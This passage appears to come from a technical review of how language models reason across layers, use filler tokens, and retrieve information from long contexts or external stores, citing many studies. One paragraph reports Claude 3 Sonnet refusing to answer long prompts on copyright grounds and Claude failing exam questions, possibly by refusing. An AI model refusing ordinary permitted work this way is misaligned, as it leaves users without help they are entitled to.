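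If the early layers hold a fact that the later layers lack, moving a vector from a late layer back to an early one should help. Biran and colleagues tested this with a method called back-patching. They recorded the residual stream at one layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the recorded vector at the same position in a lower layer. The model then continued as usual, so the vector passed through some layers twice.

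At least one choice of layers produced the right answer for 32–66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position. The figure was about 57% in Llama 3 70B at both positions. In Llama 3 8B, it was 39% at the end of the first hop and 47% at the last token. At the last token of LLaMA 2 13B, the method worked best when it moved vectors from high layers to low ones, as expected if the second hop had started too late.

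These rates measure how often at least one repair exists, and finding it required knowing the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of a higher and a lower layer. If each pair had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right answer by accident, and the pairs were independent, the search would succeed on 39% of questions. The pairs are far from independent, so accidents should be rarer, but the example shows why the search needs a control with random changes. The finding that back-patching "kept" 100% of the correct answers is weak for the same reason, since an answer counts as kept if even one pair leaves it correct.

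### Context that arrives after the question has read the word

In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori and colleagues included such a control. One kind of prompt tested the "bank" error, with a sentence about a fishing rod as the clue. The others covered professions and capital cities that the text had just renamed. The researchers added up to five irrelevant sentences from Wikipedia and asked two yes-or-no questions with opposite answers about each prompt. A model had to get both right, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time.

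Irrelevant sentences sharply reduced accuracy in Gemma 2 9B. Patchscopes readings showed that they also made the vector for "bank" encode a riverside at a later layer. Information moved from "bank" to the question's tokens mostly in the middle layers. Blocking attention to the sentence about the fishing rod reduced accuracy only when the researchers did it in the first half of the layers. Whatever the vector for "bank" came to encode after about layer 20 no longer affected the answer.

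Back-patching the vector for "bank" raised accuracy on all three kinds of prompt. Adding random noise to the vector helped only a little, even though the researchers tried many noise samples for each question.

The earlier study had not separated two reasons why returning a late vector to a lower layer could help: other tokens can read it in time, and the vector itself gets processed again. To remove the extra processing, the researchers held the vector fixed by inserting it at every layer between the target and the source. Accuracy improved about as much as before. The model therefore had enough layers to work out the word's meaning, but the question's tokens read the word before that meaning was available.

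This result does not carry over directly to the Yoko Ono example. In the bank example, the model only has to finish interpreting one word before another token depends on it, whereas the second hop in the Yoko Ono example requires a new lookup. Both studies also used models from 2024 or earlier. Neither study offers a practical fix, because someone has to choose the word and the layers in advance.

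### Steps in order, and answers that come early

Arithmetic is the clearest example of step-by-step computation across layers. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that 21, 42 and 49 appear in that order as depth increases. The order alone doesn't prove that the model used 21 to get 42, and J-lens swaps of numbers failed in the paper's test of flexible use.

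On questions about facts, the steps appear in a less regular order across the layers. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied Patchscopes to two-, three- and four-hop questions in two small models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity appeared before the answer. On four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer appeared at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, earlier than the first bridge entity, which appeared at the subject of the question at layer 5.6.

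A model can't complete a chain of four lookups before it finishes the first, so an answer that appears that early must come from some other process. Liu and colleagues suggest that the early layers recall many loosely related facts at once and that later attention layers select among them. A question that ends by asking for the capital of a country already limits the candidates to capitals, and a famous capital may well be the correct answer.

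The accuracy figures also suggest that models don't always take every step. When Llama 3 8B knew each individual fact, it correctly answered 59% of two-hop questions (609 of 1,029), 41% of three-hop questions and 41% of four-hop questions. If each extra hop were a separate chance to run out of layers, accuracy would be expected to drop again from three hops to four. But the questions also differ in other ways, and in GPT-J-6B the four-hop answer still came after the bridge entities on average, though that result is based on only 42 questions.

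### Facts that a model has learned and cannot combine

A correct answer to a two-hop question doesn't show that the model worked through both hops, because it may have guessed or remembered the answer from training. Biran and colleagues removed part of the question, which catches answers that depend only on what is left. This test can miss a memorised answer that the model recalls only when given the whole question.

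Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) used a stricter rule in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* They excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training. One of their questions asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A training text that mentions both Johansson and the United States could teach a model to connect them without using her birth year.

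Using invented facts removes the problem altogether. Balesni and colleagues trained four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on pairs of facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two facts were always in separate documents. The test asked two-hop questions about 243 triples like Russ, Hay and Showing, for which the models had seen only the single facts. The training data also included worked two-hop questions about 450 other triples. The models recalled the single facts and usually combined them when they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. An earlier version of the paper called this the "two-hop curse".

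The curse is narrower than its name suggests. Llama 3 8B could combine two invented facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It could also combine an invented fact with a real one. After learning that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, it could sometimes answer who created her favourite language. Over 17 sets of such facts, it recalled the invented fact more than 99% of the time and the real fact about 65% of the time, and it answered the combined question correctly about 20% of the time. So it combined roughly three in ten of the pairs it could recall. Memorised answers and guesses based on popularity don't explain this, because Nadia was invented for the experiment.

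The order of the layers doesn't explain the failures with two invented facts. If training spread facts evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would happen to be in a usable order, and accuracy would be near 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the order by training the first facts into layers 0–12 and the second facts into layers 12–24, but accuracy stayed at chance.

They suspect that the vector has the wrong form for a second lookup. When the model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, training shapes the vector for Hay to make the model output "Hay". To look up where Hay was born, the model needs a vector that works as an input, like the one it computes when it reads "Hay" in a text. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) gives the same explanation. It reports that when training stores a fact in the form the model reads, the model combines that fact with others more often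 than it combines facts it had learned earlier.

Ordinary training at a modest scale doesn't reliably produce the skill either. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, then asked them questions that required following a link and retrieving a birth year. The 8-billion-parameter transformers were right about 50% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt contained 500 tokens of background text.

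Larger models do much better on some two-hop tasks. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked two open models for things like the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. Without writing any steps, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) got 61% right and Kimi K2 (a trillion) got 69%. Few texts spell out such answers, so the models probably didn't memorise many of them. The comparison with the 20% above is loose, though, because the second hop here is spelling rather than another fact about the world.

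### Extra tokens without extra layers

Researchers have also tried giving models meaningless text, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 100, between the question and the answer. These filler tokens generally didn't help models released before 2024, but they help many newer models, even without training to use them. According to Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of fairly easy competition problems when it had to answer immediately, and 51% with filler. Repeating the problem several times had a similar effect.

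Filler tokens can't increase the number of serial steps available to the model. A dot in the prompt carries nothing from layer 60 back to layer 1, and neither does a dot the model writes itself, because it is the same dot whatever the model has computed. The gain has to come from parallel work. The extra positions give the model more vectors in which to hold retrieved facts and more chances to retrieve them before it uses them at the answer position. Repeating the question probably helps in a similar way, because the model can process the second copy of an early sentence using everything in the first copy, including what the question asks.

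Brauer and colleagues measured the gains on four tasks:

| Task | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Add a number to one recalled fact | 54% → 72% | – |
| Add two recalled facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Give a letter of an unnamed city or element | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a short system of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

The equations are the best evidence that the answers are not memorised, because they use nonsense variable names and random numbers. One example sets ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and asks for 3da − 79. Starting from 51, the successive results are 102, 81, 243 and 164.

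With filler dots, these values appeared across the dots in the same order by layer depth as when the model had to compute them all at the answer position. When the model wrote out its reasoning instead, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. These results fit the idea that filler spreads an ordinary forward pass over more positions, but the comparison relies on averaged plots for a single task.

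When the models added two recalled numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, researchers using the logit lens could read the first number in the early dots, the second in later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum was not. A J-lens for DeepSeek V3 showed each value most clearly at the same layer and position as the logit lens did.

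To check whether the model used the information stored at the dots, the researchers took the key-value cache at the filler positions from one question and inserted it into another. With 100 dots on the one-fact task, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th among the model's candidates, and the model gave it as its answer 13% of the time. On the two-fact task with 50 dots, replacing only the 12 positions where the first number was most readable had 93% of the effect of replacing the whole filler region, while the other 41 positions had little effect. The model could therefore use the numbers that were readable in its activations, though they rarely overrode the question itself.

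In 2026, Ryan Greenblatt tested how well frontier models chain real facts to answer two-hop and three-hop questions. Brauer and colleagues report that in these tests, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%. Some of the 18% may come from memorized answers, as with any questions about real facts. Memory is a less likely explanation for the increase, because a model that remembers an answer shouldn't need 300 more tokens to give it. But the extra positions might also help the model recall a hard fact, so the increase alone doesn't show that it chains facts better.

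Filler doesn't always help. Brauer and colleagues found no gain when the filler came before the question, and only a small gain on one task in Qwen 3 480B. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), using lists of animals or fruits as filler reduced one model's accuracy from 90.6% to nearly zero, partly because the model stopped answering in the required short format. Filler also didn't help with tasks the model couldn't do at all without it. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12 points for small models on multiple-choice exams, but those exams don't isolate serial reasoning, so the gains may have little to do with chains of steps.

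### Running the same layers again

A looped model sends each vector through the same block of layers several times before it predicts a token. A block of 20 layers that runs four times allows up to 80 serial steps with only 20 layers of weights. The second run also lets the model use a late result to retrieve facts stored in the early layers, as manual back-patching does. For example, the model could identify John Lennon in layer 15 on the first run and retrieve the fact about his marriage in layer 10 on the second.

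The back-patching results suggest that ordinary models can sometimes use a late vector in an early layer, although they weren't trained to. A model trained with loops could learn to do this more dependably, without needing someone who knows the answer to pick the layers. Lepori and colleagues propose a different kind of recurrence, in which late layers at one token feed early layers at the next. Tirosh and colleagues built a feedback channel that works this way.

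Neither design would necessarily fix the failure with Russ and Hay. The model did not combine the facts about them even when those facts were in the right order in the layers, so another run through the layers would help only if the model also learned to turn "Hay" as an answer into "Hay" as something to look up.

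## Finding information in a long context or an external store

More layers don't help if attention never picks out the right sentence. In a 100,000-token conversation, the sentence about Ruth's allergy might take up ten tokens, and the model has to find them when someone asks about sauces.

### Attention as a search

Each attention head runs its own search, scoring its current query q against the key k_i at every position so far:

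s_i = q · k_i / √d

Here d is how many numbers a query contains. The softmax function then turns the scores into the head's weights on the values:

weight_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Softmax attention gives every token some weight, unlike a search engine, which can return one result and drop the others. The weight on the right token therefore also depends on the scores of all the other tokens.

Suppose that "nuts" scores 8 higher than each of n other tokens, and that those all score the same. The weight on "nuts" is then

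e⁸ / (e⁸ + n) ≈ 2,981 / (2,981 + n)

With 1,000 other tokens, "nuts" receives about 75% of the weight. With 10,000 it receives 23%, and with 100,000 only about 3%. It still has the highest score by the same margin, and its activations haven't changed, so a probe would find the allergy there as easily as before. But the head's output now comes mostly from other tokens, an effect researchers call attention dilution.

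Dilution may do less harm than the 3% suggests, because the values of many unrelated tokens can partly cancel out and leave a faint signal that later layers still pick up. But to keep its weight at 75%, "nuts" would need a lead that grows with the logarithm of the text's length, from 8.0 at 1,000 tokens to 12.6 at 100,000. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that such leads are hard for transformers to maintain. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that if scores stay within fixed limits, the entropy of the weights (a measure of how spread out they are) grows in step with the maximum possible as the text gets longer.

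### How models keep attention sharp

In real models, several heads can search for the same sentence, several words in it may match the query, and a higher layer can search again with a better query. Developers also train models on long texts, which can teach them to produce larger leads.

Many models multiply the scores by a factor that rises with the length of the text. In Scalable-Softmax, this factor is s · log n, where n is the number of tokens. *TabICLv2* (2026) explains that each head learns its own s. If the factor in the example were 1 at 1,000 tokens, it would be 1.67 at 100,000. The lead of 8 would become 13.3, and "nuts" would receive 86% of the weight instead of 3%.

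Theoretical proposals for how fast this factor should grow range from the square root of log n to the square of log n. According to *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026), the right rate depends on how many tokens score close to the best one. If the factor is too small, the head can't separate the best match from other tokens, and if it is too large, almost all the weight lands on very few tokens. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that a single factor may not suit every head.

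Sharper attention can't correct a wrong ranking of tokens. A longer text contains more tokens that resemble the target, such as another guest's allergy, and if one of them outscores "nuts", a larger factor gives it even more weight. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) treats this failure as distinct from dilution. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* proposes replacing softmax with a function that can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. This keeps attention focused at any length, but a head that wrongly gives "nuts" a low score would then get no information from that token.

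### Heads that fetch text

Only a small share of heads seem to search long texts for specific content. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, found them with needle-in-a-haystack tests, which hide a sentence in a long, unrelated text and ask about it. One needle was a tip for visitors to San Francisco, to have a sandwich in Dolores Park when the weather is sunny. The researchers credited a head with copying a token if the model wrote that token while the head was attending most strongly to it in the needle. They then defined

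retrieval score = needle tokens that the head copied / all tokens in the needle

"Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality" (Wu et al., 2024) identifies attention heads that copy relevant information from a long context into the answer. Each model took about 600 tests in which it had to find a sentence, the "needle", inserted into a long unrelated text. Each head was scored by the share of the needle it copied. Roughly 3–6% of heads scored above 0.1, while 45–73% scored zero. Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads brought every model's result on the needle test below 50 out of 100, and masking random heads did much less damage. In one example, the needle said that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. With its retrieval heads masked, a version of Llama 2 recommended going to the beach instead. The answer was fluent and plausible,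 so a user who hadn't read the text would have no reason to doubt it.

Masking these heads also damaged written reasoning, because the model lost track of facts in the question. Masking barely affected answers that the model gave without written reasoning. Wu and colleagues suggest that these direct answers draw mostly on knowledge in the weights. This explanation fits exam questions better than maths problems, because the numbers in a maths problem are in the prompt. The 7-billion-parameter model in this experiment may have solved so few maths problems without written reasoning that masking could not lower its accuracy much.

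The retrieval score only finds heads that copy words into the answer. To choose a sauce for Ruth, the model needs to know about her allergy but may never write "nuts". Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for heads that attend from the question to the relevant passages, in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*. They used these heads' attention to select which parts of a long text to give the model. On two tests that require several pieces of information, the model did over 10% better with the selected parts than with the whole text. Its attention had evidently picked out useful passages that it used less well when given the whole text.

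The heads that do the copying also change from token to token. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), an average of 13 of Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads copied from the needle at any one step, but 238 did so at least once. Masking the heads active at each step ruined retrieval, while masking the same number of heads with the best average scores did far less damage. The comparison is a little unfair because Lin and colleagues used the model's answer to choose the active heads. They let the model produce a token, masked the heads attending to that same token in the needle, and made the model try again. Heads chosen this way are likely to matter for the answer. Still, when an experiment masks a fixed list of retrieval heads and finds no effect, other heads may have done the copying.

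### Heads that pass on what the model can report

An attention head has to select where to read from and pass on what it finds in a form that later layers can use. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examines the second step by scoring each head in the middle layers on how strongly it amplifies J-lens vectors and on whether it keeps them distinct, so that "nuts" doesn't arrive as "shellfish". The researchers calculated both scores from the weights alone and called the 1% of heads with the highest combined score "broadcast heads".

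They then switched off these broadcast heads and repeated the experiment in which the model has to name a concept implanted in its activations. The model named the concept in 9% of trials, down from 54%. Switching off the same number of random heads from the same layers caused no drop. The model's predictions on ordinary text stayed almost the same without the broadcast heads. Its most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when the random heads were off.

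The implanted concepts were J-lens vectors, so we would expect heads that pass on these vectors to matter here. The selection method also doesn't account for what determines where a head attends. Broadcast heads may therefore have no special role in finding one sentence among thousands. It would be useful to know how many of them are also retrieval heads.

### Located in the activations, missing from the answer

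*Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct early evidence that a model can locate information in a long text and still answer wrongly. It uses two tasks from *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 study which found that models used information in the middle of a long context less well than information at either end. In one task, the model had to find the code paired with a given code in a list of 100 random pairs. In the other, it had to answer a question using 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer.

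Lu and colleagues trained a linear probe on each layer's activation at the last token of the prompt to predict the position of the right pair or document. In the first task, the probe on at least one layer could almost always find the right pair, even when Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B gave the wrong code or an answer implying that the pair wasn't there. On the document task, the best probe was also more accurate than the model's answers.

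The researchers acknowledge that locating the answer differs from being able to give it. Even if the activations encode that the right pair is number 47, the model still has to copy that pair's code correctly. The researchers also didn't alter the activations, so it is unknown whether the model used the position that the probe found.

The model answered correctly less often when a probe did best at a later layer. This fits the idea that the model computes some results in layers too late for it to use them. But the model also needed more layers to locate documents in the middle of the text, and those documents may have been harder to use for other reasons.

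*DySCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in a newer model, Qwen3-8B. The model read a long list of connections between points and had to trace a route. Every point on the route had one exit, so each step only required finding the next connection. Accuracy on a single step still fell from over 90% to about 20% as the list grew to 32,000 tokens. At most steps, the retrieval heads kept ranking the right connection in the top 5%, but the amount of attention it received fell sharply, as dilution predicts.

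The top 5% is a generous criterion that would include 50 connections from a list of 1,000, so the heads may only have narrowed the search. Ye and colleagues tested whether the rest of the model could use this partial result. At each step, they took the tokens that the retrieval heads attended to most and added a constant, log β, to those tokens' scores in every head, which multiplies each token's term in the softmax formula by β. In the example with 100,000 distractors, a β of 10 would raise the weight on "nuts" from 3% to 23%.

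The change required no training and improved Qwen3-8B's results on two long-context benchmarks by up to 25% in relative terms. The outputs of a few heads therefore contained useful information that the other heads weren't using. The change only partly solved the problem, since accuracy on the route task still fell steeply as the list grew.

### Ten thousand documents

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured dilution at a larger scale. They trained a small model, BlockSearch, to read a collection of documents and write the four-digit code of the one that answers a question. It saw 256 documents at a time in training and up to 10,000 in the tests, or about a million tokens. These are its results on MS MARCO, a collection of web search questions, with the two internal measurements taken at layer 19:

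| Documents in context | Model names the right one | At least one head ranks it first | Its share of the attention output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8% | 98% | 0.91 |
| 2,500 | 43.8% | 51% | 0.19 |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 33% | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 8% | 0.01 |

The total size of the attention output shrank by only 36% over this range, so the layer still added a large vector to the residual stream. With 10,000 documents, almost all of that vector came from the wrong documents.

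The gap between what the heads find and what the model names depends on how success is counted. The table counts a success if any of the layer's 16 heads is right, although the model has no indication of which head that is. With 5,000 documents, when Gollapudi and colleagues added up the scores from all 16 heads, the right document came first for only 6% of questions, while the model itself named it for 18.8%.

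The researchers got clearer evidence by using the attention scores at layer 16 to select 256 documents and hiding the others from the later layers. With 10,000 documents from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, this raised the model's accuracy from 0.5% to 78.5%. The information needed to narrow the search was already present at layer 16, but the later layers couldn't use it when they could also attend to thousands of other documents.

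On MS MARCO, the same change raised accuracy only from 0.2% to 18.8%, mainly because the task gets much harder as similar documents accumulate. A conventional search program, which compares the question with each document separately and has no dilution, fell from 95.5% to 20.2%. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 95.0% to 16.2%, which Gollapudi and colleagues take as a sign that the problem isn't specific to their model. But since the search program did almost as badly, the Gemini result is weak evidence of dilution.

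### When the model can recite the evidence

A model can also fail on a long input even when it can repeat everything it needs from it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, split short problems into evidence and a question and put filler between them. In a separate prompt, they asked the model to recite the evidence and question, and counted only exact matches. When filler brought exam questions to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 out of 1,000 correctly, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

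The filler in that test consisted of essays, which might have distracted the model. When Du and colleagues replaced them with spaces, the model lost 48 points on a task as simple as adding up three of 50 listed numbers. They then masked the filler, so that attention could reach only the evidence and the question:

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no filler → 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral 7B, no filler → 30,000 masked tokens |
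|---|---|---|
| Add three of 50 listed numbers | 97.0% → 47.0% | 66.0% → 32.0% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 86.1% → 66.5% | 64.5% → 49.4% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 62.8% → 41.7% | 53.8% → 42.0% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 57.3% → 7.3% | 34.8% → 26.9% |

Dilution can't explain these losses, because masked tokens receive no weight. In another test, the researchers put the spaces first and the evidence right before the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral.

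Du and colleagues conclude that length alone harms performance, but their controls also allow the less surprising explanation that distance and diluted attention together might account for the whole effect. Masking the filler stopped it from competing for attention but left the evidence 30,000 positions from the question, a distance models encounter less often in training. Putting the evidence next to the question removed the distance, but the model could still attend to 30,000 spaces. No test removed both problems. Llama and Mistral encode relative rather than absolute token positions, so a prompt with masked filler at the start and the evidence beside the question would involve nearly the same computation as the short prompt.

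The model recited the text in a separate run, so "perfect retrieval" there doesn't guarantee that it retrieved the same information when it had to solve the problem. When a model recites a text, each word it writes helps it find the next. To add three numbers from the list, it has to go to particular places and combine what it finds there.

The commercial models in the study held up better. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on the maths problems and none on the additions, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the maths. But Claude's accuracy on the exam questions fell from 82.2% to 14.6%, which looks like a different kind of failure because guessing among four options would give 25%. Perhaps the model often refused to answer or replied in a form that the grader didn't accept. *Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) found similar failures in older models. Claude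 3 Sonnet often refused to answer long prompts, citing copyright concerns, and DBRX tended to summarise the text instead of answering the question.

Du and colleagues also tested a simple remedy in which the model recites the relevant evidence, then answers from a new prompt containing only the recited text and the question. On maths problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also added 5.6 points when there was no filler, so restating a problem seems to help a little at any length. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on an established long-context test. The remedy works only if the model can identify which parts of the text are relevant.

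### Long contexts in 2026

The newest models have almost no trouble with simple retrieval. OpenAI's eight-needle test hides several similar items in a long text and asks for a particular one. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% at up to a million, according to OpenAI figures relayed by the software developer Simon Willison. Ye and colleagues point out that models also have less trouble than before with information in the middle of a text, a weakness researchers described in 2023.

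The questions in these tests usually share words with the passage the model has to find. "What is Ruth allergic to?" shares a name with the sentence about Ruth, but "Who should avoid the romesco?" shares no important word with it. Du and colleagues cite work showing that retrieval gets worse when the question and the passage share few words.

Tests also get harder when each lookup depends on the one before. In GraphWalks, a model has to explore outwards from a starting point through a long list of connections. For inputs of more than 128,000 tokens, LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* lists Claude Mythos Preview at 80.0%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 61.5% and GPT-5.5 at 45.4%. The site collects scores from different developers, so test conditions may have differed. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, among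 others. They did well on several of its basic tasks with contexts of around 128,000 tokens, but much worse on harder versions.

In *LEAPS* (October 2026), leading commercial models had nearly perfect recall scores at 512,000 tokens, but on three tasks that required tracking a changing state, they were often no better than naive baselines, and sometimes worse. Many also barely beat the baselines when they had to learn a pattern from many observations. With only 50 examples per task, a single model's score could easily be off by ten points or more, but chance is unlikely to explain why so many models did badly on several tasks.

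These scores do not show that the models failed to find text. If the dinner guests swap seats 500 times, a model may find every swap and still lose track of who sits next to Ruth, because each new arrangement depends on the previous one. Written reasoning can help, and the models in *LEAPS* could reason before answering, but restating every change in a half-million-token text would take an enormous amount of writing.

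### Fetching text from outside

If a text doesn't fit in the context window, or is too long for the model to handle well, a separate program can search it. In retrieval-augmented generation, the program divides a collection of texts into passages, finds those most relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. A common method, dense retrieval, turns each passage and the question into vectors and selects the passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's.

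The model then encodes the passage again. Suppose the program finds Ruth's sentence in a conversation from last month and puts it just above the question about sauces. Attention now has to span only a few dozen tokens instead of 100,000, and there are few competing tokens. All the model's layers also process the sentence again, which gives the model another chance to compute any result that came too late or in an awkward form the first time.

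The order of the prompt can matter too. The model can take the sauces into account while it reads about Ruth only if the question comes first, because the activations at her sentence can't reflect a question that comes later. Gollapudi and colleagues say that placing the question before the documents improves performance, but they didn't put it there because the model would have had to encode the whole collection again for every new question.

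An external store holds only what has been written to it. If the model worked out from Ruth's allergy that she can't eat romesco but never wrote that down, a search can return the allergy but not the conclusion.

The search may also miss the allergy, because dense retrieval ranks text by similarity and "Which sauce should we make on Saturday?" doesn't closely resemble "Ruth is allergic to tree nuts". A model that reads the whole text can in principle pick up a less obvious connection. Dense retrieval can also struggle when relevance depends on shared wording, which fixed vectors don't always capture. Gollapudi and colleagues ran a test of this kind with 10,000 short biographies, and dense retrieval ranked a correct one first for only 2.9% of questions. The adapted version of BlockSearch did better with all the biographies in its context, but still only reached 13.5%. The key-value cache needed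 to keep them there takes roughly a thousand times as much memory as a dense index.

Even when the search succeeds, the model may not use the result well. Du and colleagues' prompts all contained everything needed for a correct answer, a condition researchers call sufficient context, but Llama still lost up to 20 points with the evidence right next to the question. A retrieval system can therefore put the right passage in the best place and still give a wrong answer, especially if it adds many other passages. Du and colleagues suggest this may be one reason such systems often stop improving, or get worse, when they retrieve more documents.

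A developer can locate the source of a system's errors by testing the same questions with different prompts. Suppose a system answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. The search found the necessary passage for 80 of the 100, and the model answers 72 of those 80 correctly when given only that passage. Of the 40 errors, 20 then come from the search, 8 occur even when the model is given only the necessary passage, and 12 occur only when other passages are included.

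If a long context is stored in a file, a model with a programming tool can also write commands to search or divide it, and only the results enter the context window. A search for "allerg" would find every use of "allergy" or "allergic", however long the file, but would miss a sentence saying that Ruth carries an adrenaline pen because of nuts. If the model infers that the search may have missed something, it could then search for "Ruth" or have a second copy of itself read the file in pieces.

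Programs are also good at tracking a changing state. If the file lists all 500 seat swaps in the same format, a few lines of code can compute the final arrangement exactly. The model would then need only to recognise that the task calls for a program and write it correctly, so a good score would be little evidence that it could follow the swaps in its own activations.

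## What written reasoning carries forward

A model without a programming tool can still follow the seat swaps by writing down the new arrangement after each one. Writing moves a result from the upper layers back to the first layer, so all the layers can work on it again. But only what the model writes can return this way, and the activations behind written reasoning often contain information that isn't in the text.

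### Another pass through the layers

Each token that a model writes starts another pass through the layers. A model with L layers that writes T tokens, counting the answer, can therefore do up to

T × L serial steps

instead of the L steps available for an immediate answer. With 80 layers and 100 tokens, the limit is 8,000.

In practice, written reasoning carries far less than this limit. Many tokens are words like "so" and "the", which carry almost no information forward from the upper layers, and filler dots carry none.

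Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out which problems transformers can solve as the number of written steps grows with the length of the input, n:

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve, however long the input |
| About log n | Little more, and nobody has identified a concrete problem where this helps |
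| About n | Tracking any system that has a fixed number of states |
| About n² | Finding out whether one-way links connect two points in a network |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time |

The seat swaps belong in the third row. Eight guests can sit in eight chairs in 40,320 ways, so there are a fixed number of seatings to track, and a model can keep track by writing a fixed number of tokens per swap. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no model with a fixed number of layers can track swap lists of every length without writing.

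To prove the results for larger numbers of steps, Merrill and Sabharwal used each written token to represent one step of a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. One token can't hold the tape's contents, but the whole text records every change to the tape, and attention can look up the latest symbol at any position. The model needs both the token, to restart the computation, and attention, to retrieve what earlier tokens recorded.

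The proof uses an idealised transformer whose attention divides the weight equally among selected tokens and gives the others exactly zero. Its normalisation differs slightly from the usual kind, and its numbers become more precise as the text gets longer. The proof also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. Some of the step counts are impractical, such as n², which is 100 million steps for an input of 10,000 tokens.

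### Seventeen bits

Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 131,072 (2¹⁷) conveys at most 17 bits. A residual stream vector of 8,192 numbers with 16 bits each takes up 131,072 bits, about 7,700 times as many as the token that the model draws from it. The real ratio is even higher, because a token conveys 17 bits only if all tokens are equally likely, and most words in a text are fairly predictable.

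The model passes information forward through its key-value cache as well as through the tokens it writes. In Llama-3-70B, the cache holds 2.6 million bits per position, while a written token carries at most about 17. The 17-bit limit applies only to information that has to get back to lower layers.

The size of the vector is also a poor measure of how much usable information it holds. The last few bits of each number are mostly rounding error, and much of the rest may be in a form that no later layer uses. Some of the most useful conclusions take very few bits, such as whether Ruth can eat the romesco, which takes only one.

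The J-space allows a rough estimate of the part that matters for reasoning. Typically about 25 J-lens vectors are active at once. Naming 25 different tokens from the vocabulary, in any order, takes

25 × 17 − log₂(25!) ≈ 425 − 84 = 341 bits

which is about 20 tokens' worth. If the J-space holds most of what the model can report and reason with, the loss at each written token is closer to 20 to 1 than to 7,700 to 1. This leaves out how strongly each vector is active and which concepts belong together, and different layers can hold different concepts, so the true figure is probably higher. Still, a model could put much of this content into a sentence or two.

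*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests treating writing and rereading as part of the model's own computation. On this view, the model's reasoning can be arbitrarily deep, but at regular intervals it has to pass through the narrow channel of written text.

### School maths without the J-space

If written steps carry results that the model would otherwise hold in its activations, damaging those activations should reduce its accuracy less when it writes out its steps. In a test reported in the same paper, the researchers removed the most active J-lens vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5, as in their other removal experiments, and gave it school maths problems from GSM8K. Its accuracy fell substantially less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers conclude that the model had written down what it would otherwise have had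 to hold in the J-space.

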